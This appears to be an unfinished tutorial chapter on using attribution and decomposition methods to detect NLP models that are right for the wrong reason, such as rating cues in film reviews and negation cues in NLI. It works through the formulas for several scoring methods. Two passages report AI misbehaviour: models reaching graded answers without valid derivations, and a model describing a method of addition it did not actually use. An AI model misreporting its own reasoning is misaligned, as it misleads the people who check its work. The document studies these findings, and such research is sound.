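# Using Explanation Methods to Debug Neural Language Models: Finding Correct Predictions Made for the Wrong Reason

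## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Explanation methods estimate which input words, parts of the network or, sometimes, training examples led a neural language model to a particular output. Developers use them for debugging, particularly to find correct answers that depend on a cue that has little to do with the task. Ordinary testing misses this fault because the model's score stays high as long as the cue and the correct answer occur together in the test data.

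Film reviews are the standard example. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. It classified 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. They then used a second model to search for a small, fluent edit that would reverse a given prediction. One review praised the characters, the acting and the comic moments, and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" made the prediction negative, even though the praise was unchanged.

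To find out whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, where editing at most about one word in twenty reversed the prediction. They counted which words the edits added or removed more often than expected by chance. Ratings such as "4/10" and "8/10" ranked near the top, along with words like "excellent" and "awful". Ross and colleagues conclude only that the model may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that classifiers of this kind learn to "largely ignore the review text" when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". The 902 reviews were selected because small edits reversed their predictions. For the other four fifths, the search had to change more of the text, so the count does not show how often a rating decides the prediction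 overall.

The other standard case comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, one per label for each premise. When they needed a false sentence, many used a negation. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of them.

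*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measures how much annotators' writing habits reveal about the correct label. The paper reports results for a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. Inference is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one should do little better than guessing, at about 35% accuracy. It reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction.

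Much larger models have the problem in another form. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined frontier language models on science benchmarks that grade only the final answer. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct lacked a valid derivation and came instead from guessing, enumeration, numerical search or working backwards from a candidate answer.

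### Models, scores and terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. From there on the network does arithmetic on the sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. At the far end it produces logits, one raw score $f_c$ for each possible output $c$, and usually turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

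$$p(c \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{\exp f_c(x_{1:n})}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x_{1:n})}$$

Classifiers and next-token predictors both produce logits to explain. A classifier produces one for each label, such as "positive" or "negative", and a next-token predictor produces one for each token in its vocabulary. The predictor generates text by picking a token, appending it to the text and running again.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), one of two architectures that recur in this field, was a standard choice for text until the late 2010s. It reads tokens in order and carries a memory vector, the cell state, from one step to the next: $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The vector $g_t$ is new material from the current token and the previous state, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, set how much old memory stays and how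 much new material enters. The gates depend on the words read so far, so one word can change how much another counts.

The transformer, which underlies BERT, RoBERTa and nearly all current large language models, processes all positions in a text in parallel. In each layer, an attention step gives every position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, so the final vector is, apart from some rescaling, the sum of the embedding and the contributions of all the layers. BERT and RoBERTa attend in both directions, while next-token predictors attend only to earlier tokens.

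An attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to one model output. Developers usually view attributions as a heatmap, with the high-scoring words in stronger colour.

A bug in a trained model may not be a faulty line of code, so the word needs a definition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes the model predict incorrectly or "learn error-causing associations". The contamination can be in the training data (a misleading background, wrong labels), in the model (weights that a coding mistake has reset) or in the input at test time (text from a domain the model never saw). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, adopt this definition for text models, but note that some researchers use "bug"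 only for implementation errors and others use it for a particularly damaging or inexplicable error on a test example. Under that last definition, the film classifier has no bug on the "7/10" review, because its prediction was correct. It does have a bug under the definition by Adebayo and colleagues, because the association between ratings and sentiment will cause errors on some other review.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but is not expected to hold when the data shift slightly. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label in a dataset that does not belong to the task. The second definition requires a way to decide which links belong. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from a purely statistical formula, in which attribute $a$ and label $y$ are linked if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. But this formula covers both "excellent"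 in a positive review, which is relevant to the task, and "never" in a contradiction, which may be only a shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, argue that standard statistics cannot draw this distinction and that a causal idea is needed. A cue is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, rewriting "the shop never closes" as "the shop is always open" removes the negation word but keeps the sentence's relation to any premise the same.

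A correlation in the data also doesn't show that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MultiNLI the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times higher when "never" is present, but this doesn't show what a trained model does with the word. Similarly, the hypothesis-only classifier proves that the cue is available, but a model that also reads the premise might ignore it. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten such cues and removed each with counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes that preserve the correct label. BERT's predictions shifted for nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa's for six. Neither model used one cue ("always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis), although its odds ratio was 10.01. The counts of nine and six may be too high, because when an input contained several cues, the edits removed them together.

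### Four cases, and why accuracy merges two of them

For any prediction, a developer can ask whether it is correct and whether it rests on sensible evidence. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022) sorts image classifiers' predictions by these two questions in a grid called the "Reasonability Matrix". The same grid works for text.

| Prediction | Evidence | Example | What it asks of the developer |
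|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sensible | A positive review, decided by the praise in it | Check that similar evidence decides other reviews |
| Correct | Not sensible | A positive review, decided by "7/10" | Find inputs where the cue and the right answer part ways |
| Incorrect | Sensible | A story question, answered from the right lines but misread | Look for a missing ability or a wrong label |
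| Incorrect | Not sensible | An entailed sentence called a contradiction because of "never" | Trace the cue to the training data, then look for correct answers that rest on it |

The misread story comes from a real reading-comprehension example reported by Ross and colleagues. A shaken passenger climbs out of a friend's small plane and thanks him for "those two trips", his first and his last. The question is how often he went up, and the model answered "twice". The edit that corrected the answer rewrote the joke, so the model had relied on the relevant lines but taken them literally. Adding examples of non-literal language to the training data might help this model, but deleting a cue from the data would not.

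Any labelled test set exposes the incorrect predictions. It cannot separate the correct ones that rest on good evidence from those that rest on a cue, and the reason is simple. Developers usually hold out a random part of their data for testing, so training and test examples come from the same distribution $P$. Take two decision rules $f$ and $g$, one intended and one a shortcut. Their accuracies can differ by no more than the probability that they disagree:

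$$|\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big)$$

If the cue nearly always accompanies the right label, the right-hand side is close to zero. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same small difference.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small network classified new pictures of this kind easily but guessed at random once the positions changed, because it had learned location. Classifying by shape would also have solved the original test, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

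Average accuracy on real data can hide this failure. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI and got 82.5% average test accuracy. When the examples were divided into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present, accuracy on the worst group was 65.7%. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs were entailments with a negation word. If a test set had the same share of these pairs, a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 0.7 percentage points of average accuracy.

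One remedy is to build test data on which the rules give different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge". If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, it no longer does, but the rule still gives the answer "entailment". MultiNLI's training data contains 2,158 pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it, so a model gains little in training by learning a better one. McCoy and colleagues generated thousands of sentence pairs on which this rule or one of two narrower versions of it fails. Four models with high MultiNLI scores, including BERT, mostly got under 10% of these pairs right, where chance is 50%.

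That is strong evidence of a shortcut, but McCoy and colleagues had to guess the shortcut before they could write the test. Developers can compute an attribution without such a guess, using an ordinary review that the model classified correctly. If "7/10" gets the highest score, they have a possible shortcut to investigate.

### Bad model or bad explanation

All this assumes that the explanation describes the model accurately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the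 worst outcome, because it influences the legal decision without giving any sign that it is wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a real example from arithmetic. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined features that do addition with a kind of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which leaves out the lookup.

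Jacovi and Goldberg argue that showing an explanation method's output to people measures only plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their job does not show that the explanations reflect the model's reasons either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a strict yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail somewhere, and it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

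An odd highlight in a heatmap can mean a bad model or a bad explanation, and a developer cannot tell which from the heatmap alone. Bastings and colleagues show heatmaps from four common attribution methods for the same BERT sentiment classifier and the same sentence from a film review. One method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gives it a middling score, and the other two give it the lowest. If a developer suspected that the model had tied certain names to good or bad reviews, one heatmap would support the suspicion and two would count against it.

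A sensible highlight can be just as misleading. Suppose the heatmap highlights "not" in the contradicting hypothesis about the bamboo sticks. A model that compares the two sentences would need that word, but so would a model that counts negations and doesn't use the premise. The highlight could be fully faithful to either model, and it would look sensible for both.

A heatmap for one input also may not show how the model behaves in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, start with a review that a RoBERTa model correctly classifies as positive. The word "memorable" has an attribution of 0.48 and "for" has −0.02, suggesting that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores filler. The researchers tested the rule that words more positive than "memorable" should score at least 0.48, and it held 3.1% of the time across the data. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had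 to widen the range to −0.01 to 1, which is too broad to be of much use. More than a third of filler words also had non-negligible attributions.

### What makes a reason wrong

Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and film ratings are an example. When Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to turn negative reviews into positive ones without unnecessary changes, one of the recurring edits was to raise the rating, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. People evidently treat a rating as part of a review's sentiment. The classifier's reliance on ratings is a problem only if the model will run on data where that rule fails, such as reviews from a site where the stars are not part of the text, or reviews that quote somebody else's score in order to disagree with it.

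The word-overlap rule is more clearly wrong, because its error doesn't depend on the dataset. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not mean that the actor paid the judge, and a model that treats the two sentences as equivalent because they share words ignores English grammar, even on pairs where its answer is correct.

Other cues are objectionable because they are unfair. Classifiers for toxic comments tend to rely on identity words, so they can flag a harmless comment because it mentions a religion or a sexual orientation. The correlation between identity words and abuse might hold up well on new data, since abusive comments often name the group they target, but it would still be a bad reason to remove a particular person's comment.

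A model can do better than another by one of these standards but not by a second. RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT, had mostly stopped using the word-overlap rule but still relied on an unfair shortcut between identity groups and toxicity. On the test set by McCoy and colleagues, which checks for the word-overlap rule, Ravuru and Srivastava measured about 74% for RoBERTa and 52% for BERT. They also divided a large collection of online comments by toxicity label and by the identity group mentioned. BERT's accuracy on these comments was 92.6% on average but 59.0% on the worst group, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower, at 55.7%.

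Debugging follows roughly this order. The developer chooses which output to explain, scores the words or model parts behind it, and tests the scoring method on a model with a planted shortcut, where the right answer is known. The developer then searches many explanations for unsuspected cues and changes the input to confirm that the model uses them. Large language models also require tracing through long prompts and training data. Finally, the developer repairs the model and tests again to see whether the shortcut is gone or another has replaced it.

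## Choosing what to explain and scoring the words

An attribution method explains a single number. For a film review, that number could be the probability of "positive", the logit behind it, or the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits. The developer also has to decide what counts as a word, what counts as the absence of a word, and which reviews to look at. Software usually sets defaults for most of these choices, so two heatmaps of the same prediction may differ only because the tools used different defaults.

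### Probabilities and logits

Probabilities are easy to read, but they flatten out when a model is confident. Take a classifier with two labels that turns one logit $f$ into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input number changes. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Words in a review that the model classifies with high confidence therefore get tiny scores, even if the logit depends heavily on them. This makes debugging harder, because a model with a reliable shortcut will often make high-confidence predictions.

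Within one review, the factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the words' ranking. This probably explains why Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities made little difference to simple gradient methods. The switch did change the results of integrated gradients, which adds up gradients from many points with different values of $p$. The factor also matters when a developer averages a word's score across many reviews, because it gives far more weight to reviews with uncertain predictions than to those with confident ones.

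The same problem arises in instance attribution, which scores training examples instead of words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the usual training loss, $-\log p$, shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1-p$ as the model becomes confident, while the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, stays bounded away from zero. In the two-label classifier above, the log-odds are the logit.

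Logits have a different weakness when a model has one for each output and combines them with softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A word that raises both "positive" and "negative" by 2 has no effect on the prediction, but an attribution of the "positive" logit will give it a high score. Subtracting one logit from the other removes this shared part, and the result has a simple meaning:

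$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = \log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)}$$

It measures how strongly the model prefers output $a$ to output $b$.

### Why this word and not another

Explaining the difference between two outputs matters most for next-token predictors, which choose among tens of thousands of outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". It calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would have mattered just as much for "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig instead explain why the model preferred "barking" to a chosen alternative, called the foil. The attribution points to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when it is "walking".

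The calculation hardly changes. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) gives the contrastive score as the attribution for the target minus the attribution for the foil. This works for any method that gives the same scores whether it explains the difference between the two outputs directly or explains each output and subtracts. Gradient norms do not have this property, so both papers subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

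Yin and Neubig tested whether the contrastive versions of three methods point to the word that determines the correct grammatical choice, such as "teenagers" when the options are "themselves" and "herself". Where GPT-2 chose correctly, the contrastive version did better for every method on all three measures. Where GPT-2 chose wrongly, the results were mixed. In those cases, a person reading down the ranking had to check an average of 1.27 words to reach the deciding word with contrastive gradient times input, compared with 1.72 with the ordinary version. For leave-one-out, the contrastive version raised the average from 1.30 to 1.71. But these tests measure plausibility. A model that makes a grammatical error may have ignored the deciding word, in which case a faithful attribution should rank that word low.

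Ten graduate students in machine learning also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When the word GPT-2 rated more likely was wrong, the contrastive version raised their accuracy only from 48.3% to 52.3%, still close to chance.

For classifiers with few labels, contrastive attributions may add nothing to ordinary ones. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the two for a two-label sentiment model and found a correlation above 0.99. They suggest that evidence for one label is already evidence against the other. The two kinds also agreed closely for a model that sorted biographies into five medical occupations. Human annotators, however, marked four words on average when asked why someone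 was, say, a surgeon and not a physician, and eight when asked only why the person was a surgeon.

The difference has to be between logits, because a difference between probabilities can fail badly. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied speech translation systems, where "curious" can become the Italian "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). Suppose the first has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.001. If silencing part of the recording cuts the first to 0.5, the difference falls by about 0.4 almost regardless of what happens to the second, so the contrast has no real influence on the score. In English-to-French translation, heatmaps based on the difference between probabilities correlated at 0.93 with heatmaps that used no foil at all.

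Conti and colleagues replaced the difference with the fraction $p(a)/(p(a)+p(b))$, and the correlation fell to 0.33. If both outputs are single tokens, this fraction is the sigmoid of the logit difference. Silencing the 5% of the recording with the highest scores for this fraction turned feminine forms into masculine ones in over 70% of the cases where the model still produced either form. Masculine forms became feminine only about 30% of the time. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case there is no masculine cue to remove.

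With long answers from large language models, researchers must also decide where to place the contrast. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, look for the earliest token at which an answer goes wrong. Four language models propose a token, and people check the cases where at least two agree. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that corrects the answer when substituted at that point. Tan and colleagues also require a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the foil. Smaller differences are hard to trust because running the model at lower numerical precision can shift them by about 0.5.

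Most failures do not meet these conditions. Tan and colleagues found a usable pair for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in coding, instruction following and long tasks with tools. Many errors, such as a poor plan or a missing step, may not be traceable to one token.

### Words, baselines and inputs

Models process text as tokens, which may be only parts of the words people read. The rating "7/10" may be three tokens, and "7" alone does not indicate a good review. If the three tokens score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.6, taking the maximum, as Eberle and colleagues do for words, gives the rating a score of 0.9, while summing gives 0.5. Summing suits methods whose scores add up to the output, because it preserves the total. With methods that remove words, a developer can remove the whole rating at once, which will generally give a different score from removing each token separately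 and adding the results.

Output tokens may also need grouping into words. Conti and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the probability of the word, and count only the cases in which the word ends after the last token. Without that condition, the probability of the Italian "professore" would include that of the feminine "professoressa", which begins with the same letters.

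Most of the methods below compare the text with a version in which words are missing. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, so developers often replace it with a vector of zeros, the average embedding, or a token that stands for padding, an unknown word or a mask. The text with these replacements is called the baseline. None of the replacements is neutral. A zero vector usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so the model was not trained on it. BERT's pretraining includes the mask token but its training on the classification task does not, and Bastings and colleagues suggest this as one reason the unknown-word token worked better in some of their tests. It helps to run the baseline through the model by itself. If the classifier rates a text made only of mask tokens 90% negative, the attributions for a negative review explain only the difference between that score and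 the review's.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids picking a fixed baseline by averaging over every token that could have stood in a word's place, weighted by the probability the model assigns it there. The word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability after this averaging. However, a word that the context makes almost certain will score near zero, because the average consists almost entirely of the word itself.

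Which inputs to explain depends on what the developer wants to learn. A shortcut that works well on the test data causes few errors, so confident correct predictions are a better place to look for it than errors are. Neither group shows how common the problem is, and neither did the reviews selected by Ross and colleagues. Measuring that requires a random sample, so a developer might identify suspected shortcuts in the confident correct predictions and then count how often they appear in a random sample.

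### Six ways to score a word

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the number to explain, $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $b$ is the baseline and $n$ is the number of words.

The gradient norm is the simplest score:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model score every word. Each score measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in that word's embedding. Editing the text rarely produces such a small change, because the embeddings of other words are some distance away. A norm also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Some researchers average the gradient's entries instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. The mean did poorly in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, which a later section covers.

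Gradient times input costs the same and has a sign:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero. It can be far off when the output does not change linearly with the embedding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Going from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so both gradient methods would score the input as almost irrelevant.

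Integrated gradients corrects this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example by Sarpong and Commey, it gives the full 0.993. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over $K$ points, typically 20 to 300, and the cost is $K$ times that of a plain gradient. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum over words of $(x_i - b_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives

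$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

The developer can use this property, called completeness, to check $K$. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, $K$ is too small.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients and derived the method from properties that an attribution should have. Later work found counterexamples to the paper's claim that it is the only method with those properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Completeness alone does not single it out, because any smooth path from the baseline to the input produces the same total, but different paths may divide that total differently among the words.

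Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It removes each word in turn and records the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by the baseline. The score is easy to interpret because it measures the effect of an actual edit to the input. Scoring every word takes $n+1$ runs of the model, so Yin and Neubig omitted this method from their largest experiment. They computed 800 million contrastive explanations with the two gradient methods, and even these took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors, including the time to cluster the results.

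Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the words are the players:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all the words, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words to the baseline. It has the completeness property, but calculating it exactly for $n$ words takes $2^n$ runs of the model, or about a million for a 20-word sentence. IMDB film reviews are about ten times longer, so developers sample some of the orders instead.

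The value also depends on what replaces the removed words. One option is to insert the baseline regardless of the remaining words. The other is to insert words that tend to occur alongside the remaining ones. If "dreadful" remains, the second option will often put a low rating back, and "dreadful" may then get credit for the rating's effect. Sarpong and Commey consider the first option the natural choice for debugging, though it produces texts unlike any the model saw in training.

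LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w} \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Each $z$ records which words were kept ($z_i = 1$) and which were removed ($z_i = 0$), and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original text. The fitted $w_i$ are the scores. The method runs the model once for each version. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, 1,000 versions worked better than 100, and 3,000 added little. Because the versions are random, repeating the method gives somewhat different scores. With one particular choice of $\pi$, and all possible versions included, the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values.

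Transformers compute attention weights anyway, but for finding out which words changed an output, the weights are a weak substitute for any of the six methods. They show how much each position drew from the others at one step, but not what it drew or what later layers did with it. After the first layer, each position contains information from several words. In a classifier such as BERT, the weights are also the same whether one asks why the review was positive or why it was not negative. Shilpika and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace in which attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

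### Two cues that say the same thing

Suppose a negative review contains the rating "3/10" and the word "dreadful". Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the rating and the word are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the model's score for "negative" be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Either cue alone takes the score to its maximum of 1. Both are present, and the baseline is a review with neither.

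The sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change to either cue doesn't affect the score. The gradient is 0 for both, and so is gradient times input. Leave-one-out also gives 0 to both the rating and "dreadful", because when either is removed, the other keeps the score at 1.

Integrated gradients starts from the baseline and raises both cues together. The score rises at a rate of 1 with respect to each cue until both reach one half, then stays flat, so each cue gets 0.5. Shapley values average each cue's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the cues. The rating adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5, and the same holds for "dreadful".

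LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives each version of the review. If the four possible versions count equally, each cue scores 0.5. If the full review has weight 1, each version missing one cue has weight 0.5, and the version missing both has weight 0.1, each cue scores 0.2. The scores approach 0 as the weight of the version missing both cues shrinks.

A developer who relied on leave-one-out would conclude that the rating does not matter. But in a review that has "3/10" and not "dreadful", the rating alone would decide the prediction. This situation is probably common, since reviewers repeat themselves and a cue becomes a shortcut because it usually appears together with proper evidence.

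The higher scores have a blind spot too, which becomes visible when the same two cues enter other formulas:

| Model's score | What it takes to reach 1 | Gradient times input, leave-one-out | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | Either cue | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | Both cues, each adding half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | Both cues, neither adding anything alone | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

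Integrated gradients and Shapley values detect the rating in all three models but do not distinguish between them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge that they did not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". Leave-one-out distinguishes between the models but misses the rating in the first, so it makes sense to compute both kinds of score. If the leave-one-out scores add up to much less than $f(x) - f(b)$, some cues are probably redundant, and the developer should try removing them in pairs. In the first model, removing "3/10" and "dreadful" together lowers the score from 1 to 0.

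The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that, for the product $x_1 x_2$, integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 when the baseline sets both to 0. If the baseline already includes the first input, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

Real heatmaps disagree in the same way. In the "eastwood" example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gave the highest score, integrated gradients a middling one, and gradient times input and LIME the two lowest. Part of this disagreement may be only about sign. A word that pushes strongly against the prediction can have both a large norm and the most negative signed score, in which case the methods would agree that it matters. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation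 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline and way of removing words.

### What to write down

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, so that another researcher can reproduce the scores and judge what they mean. The checklist also suits a debugging log, since a developer who repairs the model will want to repeat the same measurement afterwards. The table shows a condensed version, filled in for an imaginary study of a film classifier.

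| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and the number explained | RoBERTa-large trained on IMDB; "positive" logit minus "negative" logit |
| Units and display | Whole words, with token scores summed; a rating counts as one word; signs kept |
| Baseline | The mask token in every position; the model calls this text 55% positive |
| Method and its settings | Integrated gradients, straight path, 200 steps |
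| Properties it guarantees | Scores add up to the difference in output |
| Approximation error | The sum is within 1% of that difference |
| Tests of the method | Scores change when random numbers replace the model's weights; the method finds a planted shortcut |
| Known weak points | Cannot separate redundant cues from cues that work only together |

For LIME and sampled Shapley values, the log should also contain the number of samples, the random seed and how much the scores vary between runs. It should include the display settings, which are easy to forget, because taking absolute values or cutting off small scores can change a heatmap as much as switching methods would. The checklist covers which input the researcher explained but not how they found it. A debugging log should record both, because 500 correct predictions drawn at random support a claim about how often the model uses ratings,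 unlike 20 examples chosen because they were striking.

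## Decomposing a prediction into its parts

The six methods above need only the model's output or its gradient. A decomposition method also uses the intermediate values the model computes. It works through the steps that produced a logit and splits the logit into contributions, which should add up to the original value. These contributions can come from words, phrases, layers or intercepts, the constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. Intercepts matter for debugging because a classifier may lean towards "negative" whatever the review contains, and a heatmap of the words won't show that.

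### Inside and outside a phrase

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores any phrase in a text that an LSTM has processed. The full equations of the LSTM are

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
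c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ hold learned weights, and each $b$ is an intercept. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory $c_t$ passes into the state $h_t$. After the last word, the classifier multiplies $h_T$ by one more matrix $W$ to get the logits.

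The analyst picks a phrase and splits every state in two:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. Both parts start at zero, and at each word the method computes the new pair from the previous one. After the last word, $Wh_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, where $W\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score for each label.

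Much of this is easy, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the two products: $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The sigmoid and tanh functions and the products marked $\odot$ are harder, because each requires a decision about how to divide the result between $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### Splitting a curve

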